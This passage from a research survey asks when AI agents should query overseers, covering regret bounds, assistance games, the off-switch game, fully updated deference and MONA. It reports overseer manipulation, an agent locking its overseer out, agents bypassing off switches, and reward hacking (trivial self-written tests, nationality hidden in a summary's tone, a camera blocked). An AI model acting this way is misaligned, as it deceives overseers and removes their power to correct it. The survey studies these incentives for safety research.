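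These conditions concern planning further questions about one case, and they don't justify ignoring the later decisions that an answer will improve. When one reliable answer settles the case, the agent has no sequence of questions to plan and only needs to multiply the gain by the horizon, as Kapoor and Horvitz do.

### Computing, lookahead and priors

| Method | What it looks ahead to | Computing | What has to be right |
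|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dynamic programming | All later queries and decisions | Of the order of $n^{2K}$ beliefs | The prior |
| Mind-changing cost heuristic | One run of queries, all later decisions | A short formula at each step | The prior and $\alpha$ |
| Simulated query rollouts | All later decisions, under a few fixed policies | A simulated deployment for each policy | The prior |
| BAMCP++ | All later queries and decisions | 200,000 simulations at each step | The prior |
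| Boutilier's fitted values | Further queries, one decision | Hours beforehand, then almost none | The error rate of the answers |
| Expected Myopic Gain | One query, all later decisions | Hundreds of samples for each possible query | The prior |
| Callaway and colleagues' mixture | Further steps, one decision | Training, then a short formula | The prior and the training problems |
| Martin and colleagues' search | Further queries, one recommendation | Training, then a search at each question | The users in the training data |
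| Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani's policy | Further purchases, one prediction | Minutes to hours of training, then almost none | The cases in the training data |

The learned methods depend on past data much as the others depend on a prior. If an overseer's views are unlike those of earlier users, the agent will choose questions that suit those users instead. The last method also needs training cases in which every fact is known, and few organisations will have a complete set of answers from many overseers.

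Most of these experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the prior is wrong, because Cohn and colleagues drew their test worlds from the agent's own prior, and Schulze and Evans did the same for their random environments. A wrong prior can remove all the benefit of planning. Suppose the overseer approves of late refunds in nine deployments out of ten, but the agent starts out 99.5% sure of approval. Even if the agent solves the Bellman equation exactly, it never asks over twenty requests, so it loses 9 on average, just as the one-step agent does. The opposite error is much less serious. If the true figure is 99.5% and the agent starts at 90%, it asks once and averages 18.9, compared with 19.4 for never asking.

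## Can a rule guarantee enough early questions without estimating their value?

A designer who distrusts an agent's prior can give the agent a fixed rule for when to ask, so that the agent doesn't need to calculate what an answer is worth. The designer then tries to prove that the agent's losses and its rate of asking both fall over time, whatever the overseer wants.

### Regret and sublinear querying

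These proofs are about an agent's *regret*, its total shortfall compared with a reference, usually an agent that knows what the overseer would do in every case. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of cases, so that the average shortfall per case approaches zero. Querying is sublinear if the average number of queries per case approaches zero. A useful rule has to achieve both, because an agent can achieve the first just by always asking and the second just by never asking.

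Suppose the overseer approves late refunds up to some amount, and the agent knows only that each verdict covers an unbroken range of amounts. If a new amount lies between two that got the same verdict, the agent follows that verdict. Otherwise it asks. After approvals at \$20 and \$60 and a refusal at \$200, it pays \$45 without asking but asks about \$100. It also asks about \$10, because it doesn't know that smaller refunds are safer.

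This agent never makes a mistake, so at a query cost of 1 its regret equals its number of queries. If requests arrive at random, with half of them above the overseer's limit, the expected numbers are:

| Requests so far | Queries so far | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 34 | 0.34% |

An agent that pays every refund without asking loses 5 on each one above the limit. Its regret grows linearly, reaching about 2,500 after 1,000 requests and 25,000 after 10,000.

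Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, extend this rule to requests in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that represents its meaning. For each label, the agent keeps a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the embeddings of all requests the expert has given that label. It answers by itself only when a new request falls inside one of the hulls. A guess doesn't reveal the correct label, so the agent learns only from the expert. It starts with no hulls, so it asks about every request at first and asks less often as the hulls grow.

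If the true region for each label is convex, the agent is never wrong, and its regret over $T$ requests grows no faster than $\log^d T$. No rule has a better worst-case rate when $d$ is 1. The bound soon becomes useless as $d$ increases. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million requests is 14 in one dimension, 190 in two and about 500,000 in five. In 500 dimensions, the agent would need roughly 500 answers with the same label before that label's hull had any volume. Réveillard and colleagues therefore add a setting that lets the agent guess outside the hulls. This version makes some mistakes but had lower regret than the other methods they tested, including on real question-answering data.

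The guarantee also requires requests to arrive at random. If someone always picked an amount between the largest approved refund and the smallest refused one, the agent would have to ask every time or guess. Every algorithm has linear regret against such an opponent.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

A low average loss is not enough when a single mistake can be catastrophic. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each case has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand cases without one.

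Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore define the payoff $\mu_t$ on each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and multiply the payoffs together. If $x_t$ is the situation, $y_t$ the agent's action and $\pi^m(x_t)$ the action of the overseer, whom they call the mentor, then the regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

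The goal is for this total, not just the average per step, to approach zero as deployments get longer, while the number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the deployment. The agent never sees the payoffs. When it queries, it learns only what the mentor would do.

The agent has two reasons to query:

- **Random checks.** On every step, it queries with a fixed probability $p$. It uses the answers to adjust the weights on a set of candidate policies, and it picks its default action from those policies.
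- **Unfamiliar situations.** If it doesn't make a random check, it looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If even that one is too different, it asks.

At the start there are no earlier answers, so every situation is unfamiliar. Queries prompted by unfamiliar situations become rarer as the answers cover more of the situations that come up. Random checks do not become rarer during a deployment, but the designer sets a lower $p$ for longer deployments.

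The random checks limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity test limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The second limit depends on an assumption called *local generalization*, that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation $x'$ adds little risk:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

When $n$ numbers describe each situation, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of queries grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

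Plaut and colleagues prove that if local generalization is the only assumption, any agent with sublinear queries is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. To construct that case, they divide the situations into many small sections and choose the safe action separately for each, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. The agent can query in only a few sections and must guess in the rest, and the small risks from wrong guesses accumulate. The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Because regret compares the agent with its mentor, an agent with a careless mentor can satisfy the guarantee and still be unsafe.

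A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions affect which situations come next. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state, and each lives with the consequences of its own choices. Some earlier work judged an agent only on the situations it had got itself into, so an agent trapped where every action is equally bad counts as performing perfectly. Under the stricter definition, Plaut and colleagues still prove that regret and queries are both sublinear, even with infinitely many possible states.

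In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor, because one may be too costly or impractical at scale, and let the agent abstain in unfamiliar situations. This works when situations are drawn from a fixed distribution. But if every situation is far from what the agent knows, it has no safe way to discover where acting would help.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

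An agent can also decide when to ask by comparing several models of its overseer. Suppose two models are plausible. For a particular late refund, one gives a 90% chance that the overseer approves and the other gives 60%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, have the agent take each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. It pays the refund with probability 0.6, declines with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. In general, the query probability is

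$$\theta_q = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi(a \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $\Pi^\alpha$ is the set of plausible models. A model counts as plausible if its weight in the agent's beliefs is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ includes more models, so the agent asks more.

If all the plausible models predict that the overseer approves 60% of such requests at random, the agent does the same without asking. It asks only when the models' predictions differ, and they differ most at the beginning, when it has few answers to tell the models apart. Each answer shifts weight towards the models that predicted it.

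Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had to learn 12 frequencies, each with three possible values, which makes 531,441 models. It made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps, about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

Cohen and colleagues assume in their theorems that one of the models describes the overseer exactly, which they concede is often unrealistic. The designer must also set $\alpha$ well below the prior weight of that model without knowing which model it is.

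Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier designed an agent that pursues rewards and is not limited to copying its mentor. It considers the most probable models of the world until they cover a set share of its beliefs, say 95%, and judges every plan by its worst result in any of them. Let $Y$ be the value of its best plan by this standard, on a scale from 0 to 1. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its beliefs and calculates $X$, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It hands control to the mentor if

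$$X > Y + Z \quad\text{or}\quad Y = 0$$

where $Z$ is a positive random number. If $Z$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, an agent with $X = 0.8$ and $Y = 0.3$ defers with probability 25%. If the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability drops to 5%.

Schulze and Evans found that Thompson sampling, which also draws a model at random, never leads an agent to accept a penalty to see its rewards. Drawing a model at random works here because the agent can't carry out the mentor's policy by itself, so it has to defer to the mentor.

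Early on, the agent considers many worlds possible, and in the worst of them its best plan may be worth nothing, so it keeps deferring to the mentor. As evidence accumulates, its leading models converge on the truth, its own policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter can't say how long this takes, and they know of no finite performance bounds for environments this general. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event on its own initiative.

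In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give the agent beliefs that allow for very large negative rewards. The agent yields to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best policy falls too low. It also follows a randomly chosen mentor for a while at random times, less and less often, so that it doesn't miss good strategies the mentors know.

A real agent could only approximate these beliefs. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out when an approximation preserves the decision to yield. If the agent raises its threshold by the bound on its prediction error times the width of the reward range, it will yield whenever the exact agent would, and also in some cases where the exact agent would not. The bound may be hard to establish for dangerous situations, because they may be rare in training.

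### Correcting an answer before using it

An agent can also pay for an answer without following it exactly. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) give the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts may be worth the fee only if the agent subtracts the bias.

The agent has to learn the correction from answers it has bought. Its early corrections are poor, so the answers look less useful than they could become. If the agent then stops buying them, it never improves the correction, which is another form of incomplete learning. To prevent this, Montreuil and colleagues calculate how much of the past loss could come from the unfinished correction and favour experts whose corrected answers might still prove good. Total regret, including fees, then grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}\log T$, provided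 that fairly simple formulas describe the best corrections and the remaining risk. In tests on four data streams, the method had a lower total of errors and fees than seven methods that use the answers unchanged.

Here the agent sees the true outcome after every round, whether or not it asked. That assumption suits weather forecasting, but an agent rarely learns its overseer's considered judgment without asking for it. An agent that wanted to correct its overseer's hurried replies would need another way to check its corrections.

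### One real answer for 100,000 predictions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed a problem in which almost none of an answer's value comes from the present decision. In Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, a system predicts a human's answers to 100,000 questions a day, and the human has time to answer only one of them. A day is good only if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable. The aim is to minimize the number of bad days, even if the errors occur in the worst possible places.

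Suppose the system always fails on one of 100,000 standard questions, and every question comes up every day. A question picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the faulty one. If it is, the human's answer turns today and the next 3,649 days, ten years in total, from bad to good. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.00001 good days today and about 0.036 over the ten years, so more than 99.9% of the value comes later. A one-step agent counts only today's value, so it would ask only if the burden of asking were less than 0.00001 good days.

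Christiano measures the system's errors in bits of log loss, a standard penalty for giving a low probability to what happens. Over any sequence of training answers, the system loses at most 10 bits more than some predictor that is good enough. A bad day requires at least one bit of extra loss among the day's questions. A random question reveals on average only a hundred-thousandth of that loss, so removing the errors can take $10 \times 100{,}000$, or a million, bad days, which is about 2,700 years.

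No strategy seems able to guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. In the worst case, there are about a thousand ($2^{10}$) equally likely models of the human, each with one prediction that the others don't share, so one answer may eliminate only one model. A designer who could see each model's predictions could reach this limit by asking the question the models disagree on most each day. But with a powerful predictor, the designer may see only the final predictions. The predictor could try to forecast which questions it will get wrong, but the designer still couldn't tell whether a good predictor would have done better on them. Christiano left the problem open and thought it might be impossible to solve without further assumptions.

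Searching for contested questions is also risky, because a malicious model could disagree with the others on a strange question that is harmful to put to a human. A reply, *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, suggests using only questions that come up naturally, so that a malicious model can wait for a suitable question but can't invent one. If the models with good records agree, the system gives their answer. If they disagree, it asks the human and scores each model on the result.

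This is close to *KWIK* learning, short for "knows what it knows", in which a learner must either predict accurately or admit that it can't. If the learner has 100 models that each give a definite answer, one of which is always right, it asks at most 99 times, because the answer to each contested question eliminates at least one model. According to Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, such guarantees are hard to get for anything more complicated than a small set of models or linear predictors. The method also assumes that the human can answer every contested question. If five come up on a day when the human has time for one, the system has to guess the answers to the other four.

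### The price of a guarantee

In the original refund example, asking one question can protect against a bad prior at the risk of only a small loss. Suppose an agent handles twenty requests and always asks about the first one, however sure it is. It loses 0.5 on average if the overseer approves in 99.5% of deployments, but gains 9 if she approves in only 90%.

The full rule from Plaut, Zhu and Russell loses much more reward to queries. With twenty requests, each described by one number, their formula sets the probability of a random check at 61%, so the agent makes about twelve checks even though one answer would settle everything. If each query subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and the overseer approves in 90% of deployments, the agent would average at most 6, compared with 8 if it never asked. The rule does, however, avoid the loss of 100 in the deployments where she disapproves.

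Their guarantee is for long deployments, but length helps only slowly when situations are complex. For a million cases, the same formula gives:

| Numbers that describe each situation | Share of cases with a random check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 97% |

These are the checks the agent would actually make, not just an upper limit. With ten numbers, the share would fall to 10% only in a deployment of $10^{42}$ cases. The rule ignores the burden a query puts on the overseer, so the agent would make the same checks whether the overseer is free or overwhelmed.

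For the imitator, the guarantee is far more pessimistic than the behaviour. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_q^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the prior weight of the true model. In the restaurant test, with equal weight on every model, the right-hand side is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The left-hand side can't exceed the number of steps, so the bound rules out nothing in any realistic deployment. The imitator nevertheless asked only 487 times.

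A better starting belief improves the bound. Cohen and colleagues suggest beginning with consecutive queries and treating the agent's resulting beliefs as its new prior. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining models, about twenty answers would reduce 531,441 equally likely models to one. But the initial queries hardly help if each wrong model disagrees with the overseer only once, and each on a different occasion. Every answer then eliminates at most one model, as in Christiano's worst case.

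## Should the agent or its designers weigh the long-run value?

Someone has to look ahead over the whole deployment to account for an answer's later value. Most of the methods described so far leave this to the agent, which then chooses its actions partly for their effect on results months away. Some alignment researchers would rather not build agents that choose this way. The foresight that leads an agent to ask a useful question early could also lead it to influence its overseer or avoid correction. A short-sighted agent has less reason to do either, but it asks too little early on. Its designers could try to compensate by doing the long-run calculation themselves and building the result into its rules or training.

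### Questions as moves in a game

The case for leaving the calculation to the agent comes from work on *assistance games*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistance game as one in which an assistant and a user act in a shared environment and share a reward function, but the assistant is initially uncertain what that function is. Asking the user a question is one of the assistant's possible actions. Under the best policy, the assistant asks when the expected benefit over the rest of the game exceeds the reward lost by asking, so it needs no separate rule for queries.

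Rohin Shah and colleagues argue for this approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They contrast it with reward learning, where an agent first learns what a person wants and then acts on it. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is out, without knowing which filling she wants. An assistance agent makes the dough, which every pie needs, and leaves the choice of filling until she is back. In another, the robot asks how to dispose of wormy apples only if it finds worms. An agent that has to finish learning before it acts would need to ask about worms in advance, in case there were any.

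These demonstrations in toy kitchens show that an agent can get such behaviour from planning its questions and actions together, but they don't measure how much time this would save a real overseer. They also depend on the agent solving the game, which is as hard as solving the Bellman equation for queries.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents what it describes as the first provably efficient algorithms for repeated assistance games. It measures the assistant's shortfall against the best pair of policies that the human and the assistant could have followed in hindsight. However, the assistant learns by watching what the human does, without penalty, so the result doesn't cover queries that carry one.

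### When shaping the answer pays

*AssistanceZero* also claims that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant is trying to increase the user's true reward and fooling her doesn't increase it. An agent rewarded for her stated approval, however, could earn more by fooling her.

Take the refund example at its original stakes, with twenty requests, a query cost of 1 and a 0.9 probability of approval. Suppose the agent could, for the same cost as a query, send a message so persuasive that the overseer decides to approve every late refund. If its reward depends on the view she holds when each payment goes out, persuading her is worth $20 - 1 = 19$, while an honest question is worth 17. With only one request, persuading her is worth 0 and paying without asking is worth 0.4. So the long-run agent persuades her and the one-step agent leaves her alone. (If the message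 cost less than 0.6, the one-step agent would send it too.)

The argument assumes that the agent counts later rewards, that those rewards depend on what the overseer comes to say or think, and that changing her mind is easier than finding out what she already wants. A one-step rule weakens the first assumption. The second doesn't hold in assistance games, which treat what she wants as a fixed fact $\theta$ that persuasion doesn't alter. There, her reply has no value to the agent if it knows she will say "yes" whatever she wants.

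More generally, an agent can't expect a question to make refunds look better on average, because the beliefs it might hold after the answer average out to its current belief. This theorem assumes that the agent models the overseer accurately. An agent that doesn't realize how much its wording sways the overseer has no motive to slant the question, but it will still treat a "yes" that its wording produced as evidence.

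Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considers agents that update their own values as they receive information. Such an agent in effect selects its future values, and its present values can give it a motive to influence the selection. A designer who wants to rely on the assistance-game argument must therefore ensure that the agent treats the overseer's wishes as something to discover. It is uncertain whether training a language model over long deployments would produce that attitude.

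### When the agent can already predict the answer

Even an agent with no wish to influence its overseer may stop listening to her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action of unknown value $U$ to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait, in which case the human can switch it off. If she does so exactly when the action would be bad for her, the robot's incentive to wait is

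$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\} \ge 0$$

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that $\Delta$ is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative, and compares this result to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. For one late refund, the two terms are 0.9 and 0.5, so $\Delta$ is the smaller of the two, 0.5, which is also what the overseer's answer was worth on one request.

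The incentive shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. At a 99.9% probability of approval, it is 0.005. That is enough in the off-switch game, where waiting costs nothing, but not if every query costs 1. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also find that an AI system will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility, and they add message costs to the model. Counting later decisions only postpones when the agent stops asking. Even with a reliable overseer and a thousand requests to come, the refund agent stops once its probability of disapproval falls to 0.02%.

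Waiting also differs from asking in that the agent can ignore an unreliable answer but can't ignore being switched off. Suppose the overseer makes the wrong call on 10% of payments, stopping good ones and letting bad ones through. At a 0.9 probability of approval, waiting is worth 0.76 and acting 0.4. Above a probability of about 0.978, acting is worth more, so the agent would rather bypass her even though there is no penalty for waiting.

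Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for normally distributed beliefs. As an example of when bypassing the human is right, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

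### Fully updated deference

Researchers disagree about what this means for very capable agents. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes one such dispute. CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, favours assistance games, but MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, thinks they won't keep an AI system open to correction.

In MIRI's argument, the agent defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But the agent can acquire that knowledge by watching people, reading what they write and asking them questions. Eventually it has all the evidence it can get. If it is still uncertain, more answers won't help, so it averages over the remaining possibilities and acts like an agent with a fixed goal. If none of the possibilities it considered was what people really want, that goal is wrong, and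 the agent no longer has any reason to let them correct it.

Alexander illustrates this with an AI that plans to tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and isn't quite sure which colour that is. This AI could sincerely want to ask about colours, but it would never ask whether people want the paperclips, because no answer it considers possible would change its plan.

An agent that looks ahead may stop deferring before it has learned everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the human is the only source of information in their model, and that if there were others, the robot might disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide for itself. Suppose the refund agent could lock the overseer out for a day and learn her view from her old emails with 99% accuracy. By its own estimate this is worth $0.9 \times 0.99 - 0.1 \times 5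 \times 0.01 = 0.886$, more than the 0.76 it expects from waiting for her error-prone decision. An agent that plans ahead would therefore lock her out, while a one-step agent would wait because it considers only what it can do now.

Defenders of assistance games reply that the problem is the agent's prior. If the prior gives some weight to what people really want, and the evidence can distinguish it from the alternatives, a fully updated agent will know what they want. If it then refused to be switched off, it would be right by people's own standards. Similarly, locking the overseer out would give her better decisions if her emails are as informative as the agent thinks. A more modest reply is that agents may still have a lot to learn, and that their uncertainty is useful protection until they have learned it.

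The first reply makes safety depend on getting the prior right, but one of the main reasons to have an off switch is that the prior may be wrong. This is a serious objection for queries too, because an agent with the wrong prior sees no value in the question that would expose the mistake. The second reply is plausible, but nobody has shown how long the protection lasts. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, which studies an early formal version of assistance games, suggests that the behaviour it found falls short of full openness to correction but may still protect against the most catastrophic outcomes.

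The theorems about the off-switch game are not in dispute. The fully updated deference argument and the replies to it are informal arguments about what agents far more capable than today's would do.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or defer to oversight. The off-switch game is a special case with a single decision. The incentive to defer comes from the rewards the agent has learned, not from built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. This incentive could in principle remain after the agent learns to predict the overseer's answers, but then somebody has to decide how large it should be.

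### Early queries set by designers

The simplest way for designers to account for long-run value is to require some queries. They could make a one-step agent ask about the first late refund, or about randomly chosen requests, often at first and rarely later. They could also let the agent decide when to ask but give it a bonus for each question, which is equivalent to lowering the query cost in its calculation.

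The table compares these options over twenty requests at the original stakes. The overseer approves in nine deployments out of ten. The figures are averages after subtracting query costs, and they exclude the bonus itself. In the last column, the agent starts out far too confident.

| Rule | Agent starts 90% sure | Agent starts 99.5% sure |
|---|---|---|
| One-step agent, no help | 8 | 8 |
| Agent that plans over all twenty requests | 17 | 8 |
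| One-step agent, required to ask about the first request | 17 | 17 |
| One-step agent, random half of the first five requests, then 2% | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| One-step agent, random 10% of all requests | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| One-step agent, bonus of 0.95 per question | 17 | 8 |

These numbers are calculated from one example, not measured in experiments. They still show an advantage of required queries, which happen regardless of what the agent believes. Designers may also be better able to judge how often an agent's confident predictions are wrong, because they can compare many deployments while each agent sees only its own.

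Random selection does worse here than asking once at the start, because the first check may come late and the checks continue after the agent knows the answer. But the agent can't steer the overseer towards convenient cases, since it doesn't choose which ones she sees. The later checks would also reveal whether she had changed her mind, a possibility this example leaves out. The agent could still slant the wording of a question, unless the designers also fix the wording.

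A flat bonus has to be the right size. A bonus between 0.5 and 1 makes the agent in the middle column ask once, because another question is worth nothing to it after a reliable answer. With a bonus above 1, the agent makes a net gain on every question and asks about all twenty requests. A bonus of 0.95 also makes the agent ask about facts that will never come up again whenever the answer is worth more than 0.05 on the present case.

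No flat bonus for asking works when the agent starts out 97% confident and the hurried overseer's replies are right 80% of the time. A single reply can't change the agent's decision, so a bonus below 1 has no effect, and a larger one makes the agent keep asking indefinitely. Designers would have to reward only the questions likely to be useful later, which requires judging each question.

### Approval in place of foresight

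A team at Google DeepMind has developed a training method along these lines, though not for queries. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, want to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. This is when an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, neither of which would be enough without the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum of present and future rewards, so it can discover such strategies. MONA trains the agent to choose each action $a$ in state $s$ for its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later:

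$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big(r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. "Myopic" describes only what the training rewards. The agent can still make long plans, but training rewards just those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

By the paper's Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not any later states or rewards. It could therefore gain from making a question look useful to whoever approves it, but not from an answer that makes later approval easier to get.

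Theorem C.3 shows that the agent's policy is the best possible over the long run if the approval equals the value of continuing optimally. This applies directly to queries if the agent's belief counts as part of the state. On the first of the twenty refund requests, asking is worth −0.1 immediately and 17.1 over later requests, for a total of 17. Paying is worth 0.4 immediately and 16.1 over later requests, for a total of 16.5. An agent that maximizes only this one-step sum asks at the right time. The theorem doesn't provide a way for an overseer to arrive at the 17.1 and the 16.1.

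The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned a reward based on how many of those tests it passed. The first reward covered only whether the tests were correct. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on held-out ones.
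- **Reviewing loans.** The model had to summarize an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. With MONA it didn't, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.
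- **Pushing boxes.** In a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the task. Agents trained with a long horizon blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. The MONA agent didn't. Approval with a lot of random error still gave good results, if the researchers chose a suitable horizon.

The agent couldn't ask its overseer anything in any of these experiments, so they don't test whether approval would make an agent ask enough. The first comes closest, because the model writes the tests that someone will later use to judge its work. An agent that writes questions to its overseer is in a similar position, since it will later act on the answers. If training rewarded it for results over the whole deployment, it might learn to ask questions that commit the overseer to easy standards. This is a conjecture by analogy, but the loan experiment makes it more plausible,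 because the model there learned to pass on hidden information without anyone suggesting it.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and the reward hacking returned. Designers should therefore be careful about rewarding a question by how much better the agent did after it got the answer. An agent that asked a leading question might score well, because the overseer would object to less of what it did afterwards. By MONA's reasoning, the overseer should judge the question beforehand, from what she knows about her own work and how often such cases come up.

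The overseer might judge badly because she doesn't know what the agent can already predict, so she could approve of questions it doesn't need to ask. The agent could explain why it wants to know, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent argue for its actions makes single-step reward hacking more likely. Judging each question also takes her time, which the query cost was supposed to measure. However, she could make the judgments during training, and they could be used to train a reward model that the agent can later follow without help.

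MONA has limits that would carry over to asking. It doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user or hard-coding test results, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists hard-coded test solutions among the ways that current agents often cheat. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, which might include asking an odd question whose use becomes clear only much later. There is no proof that a shorter horizon always means fewer hacks, because an agent can set up a hack by accident and then exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they think monitoring is usually enough.

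How approval should be built is still an open question. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a March 2026 preprint, reproduces the published contrast in the box-pushing task and adds several kinds of approval learned from data, to begin mapping how MONA's protection changes with the source of approval. The agent still pushes two boxes on a grid and has no overseer to ask. A direct test would give a short-sighted agent a long series of related decisions, a real query cost, and an overseer who approves or disapproves of each question before answering it.
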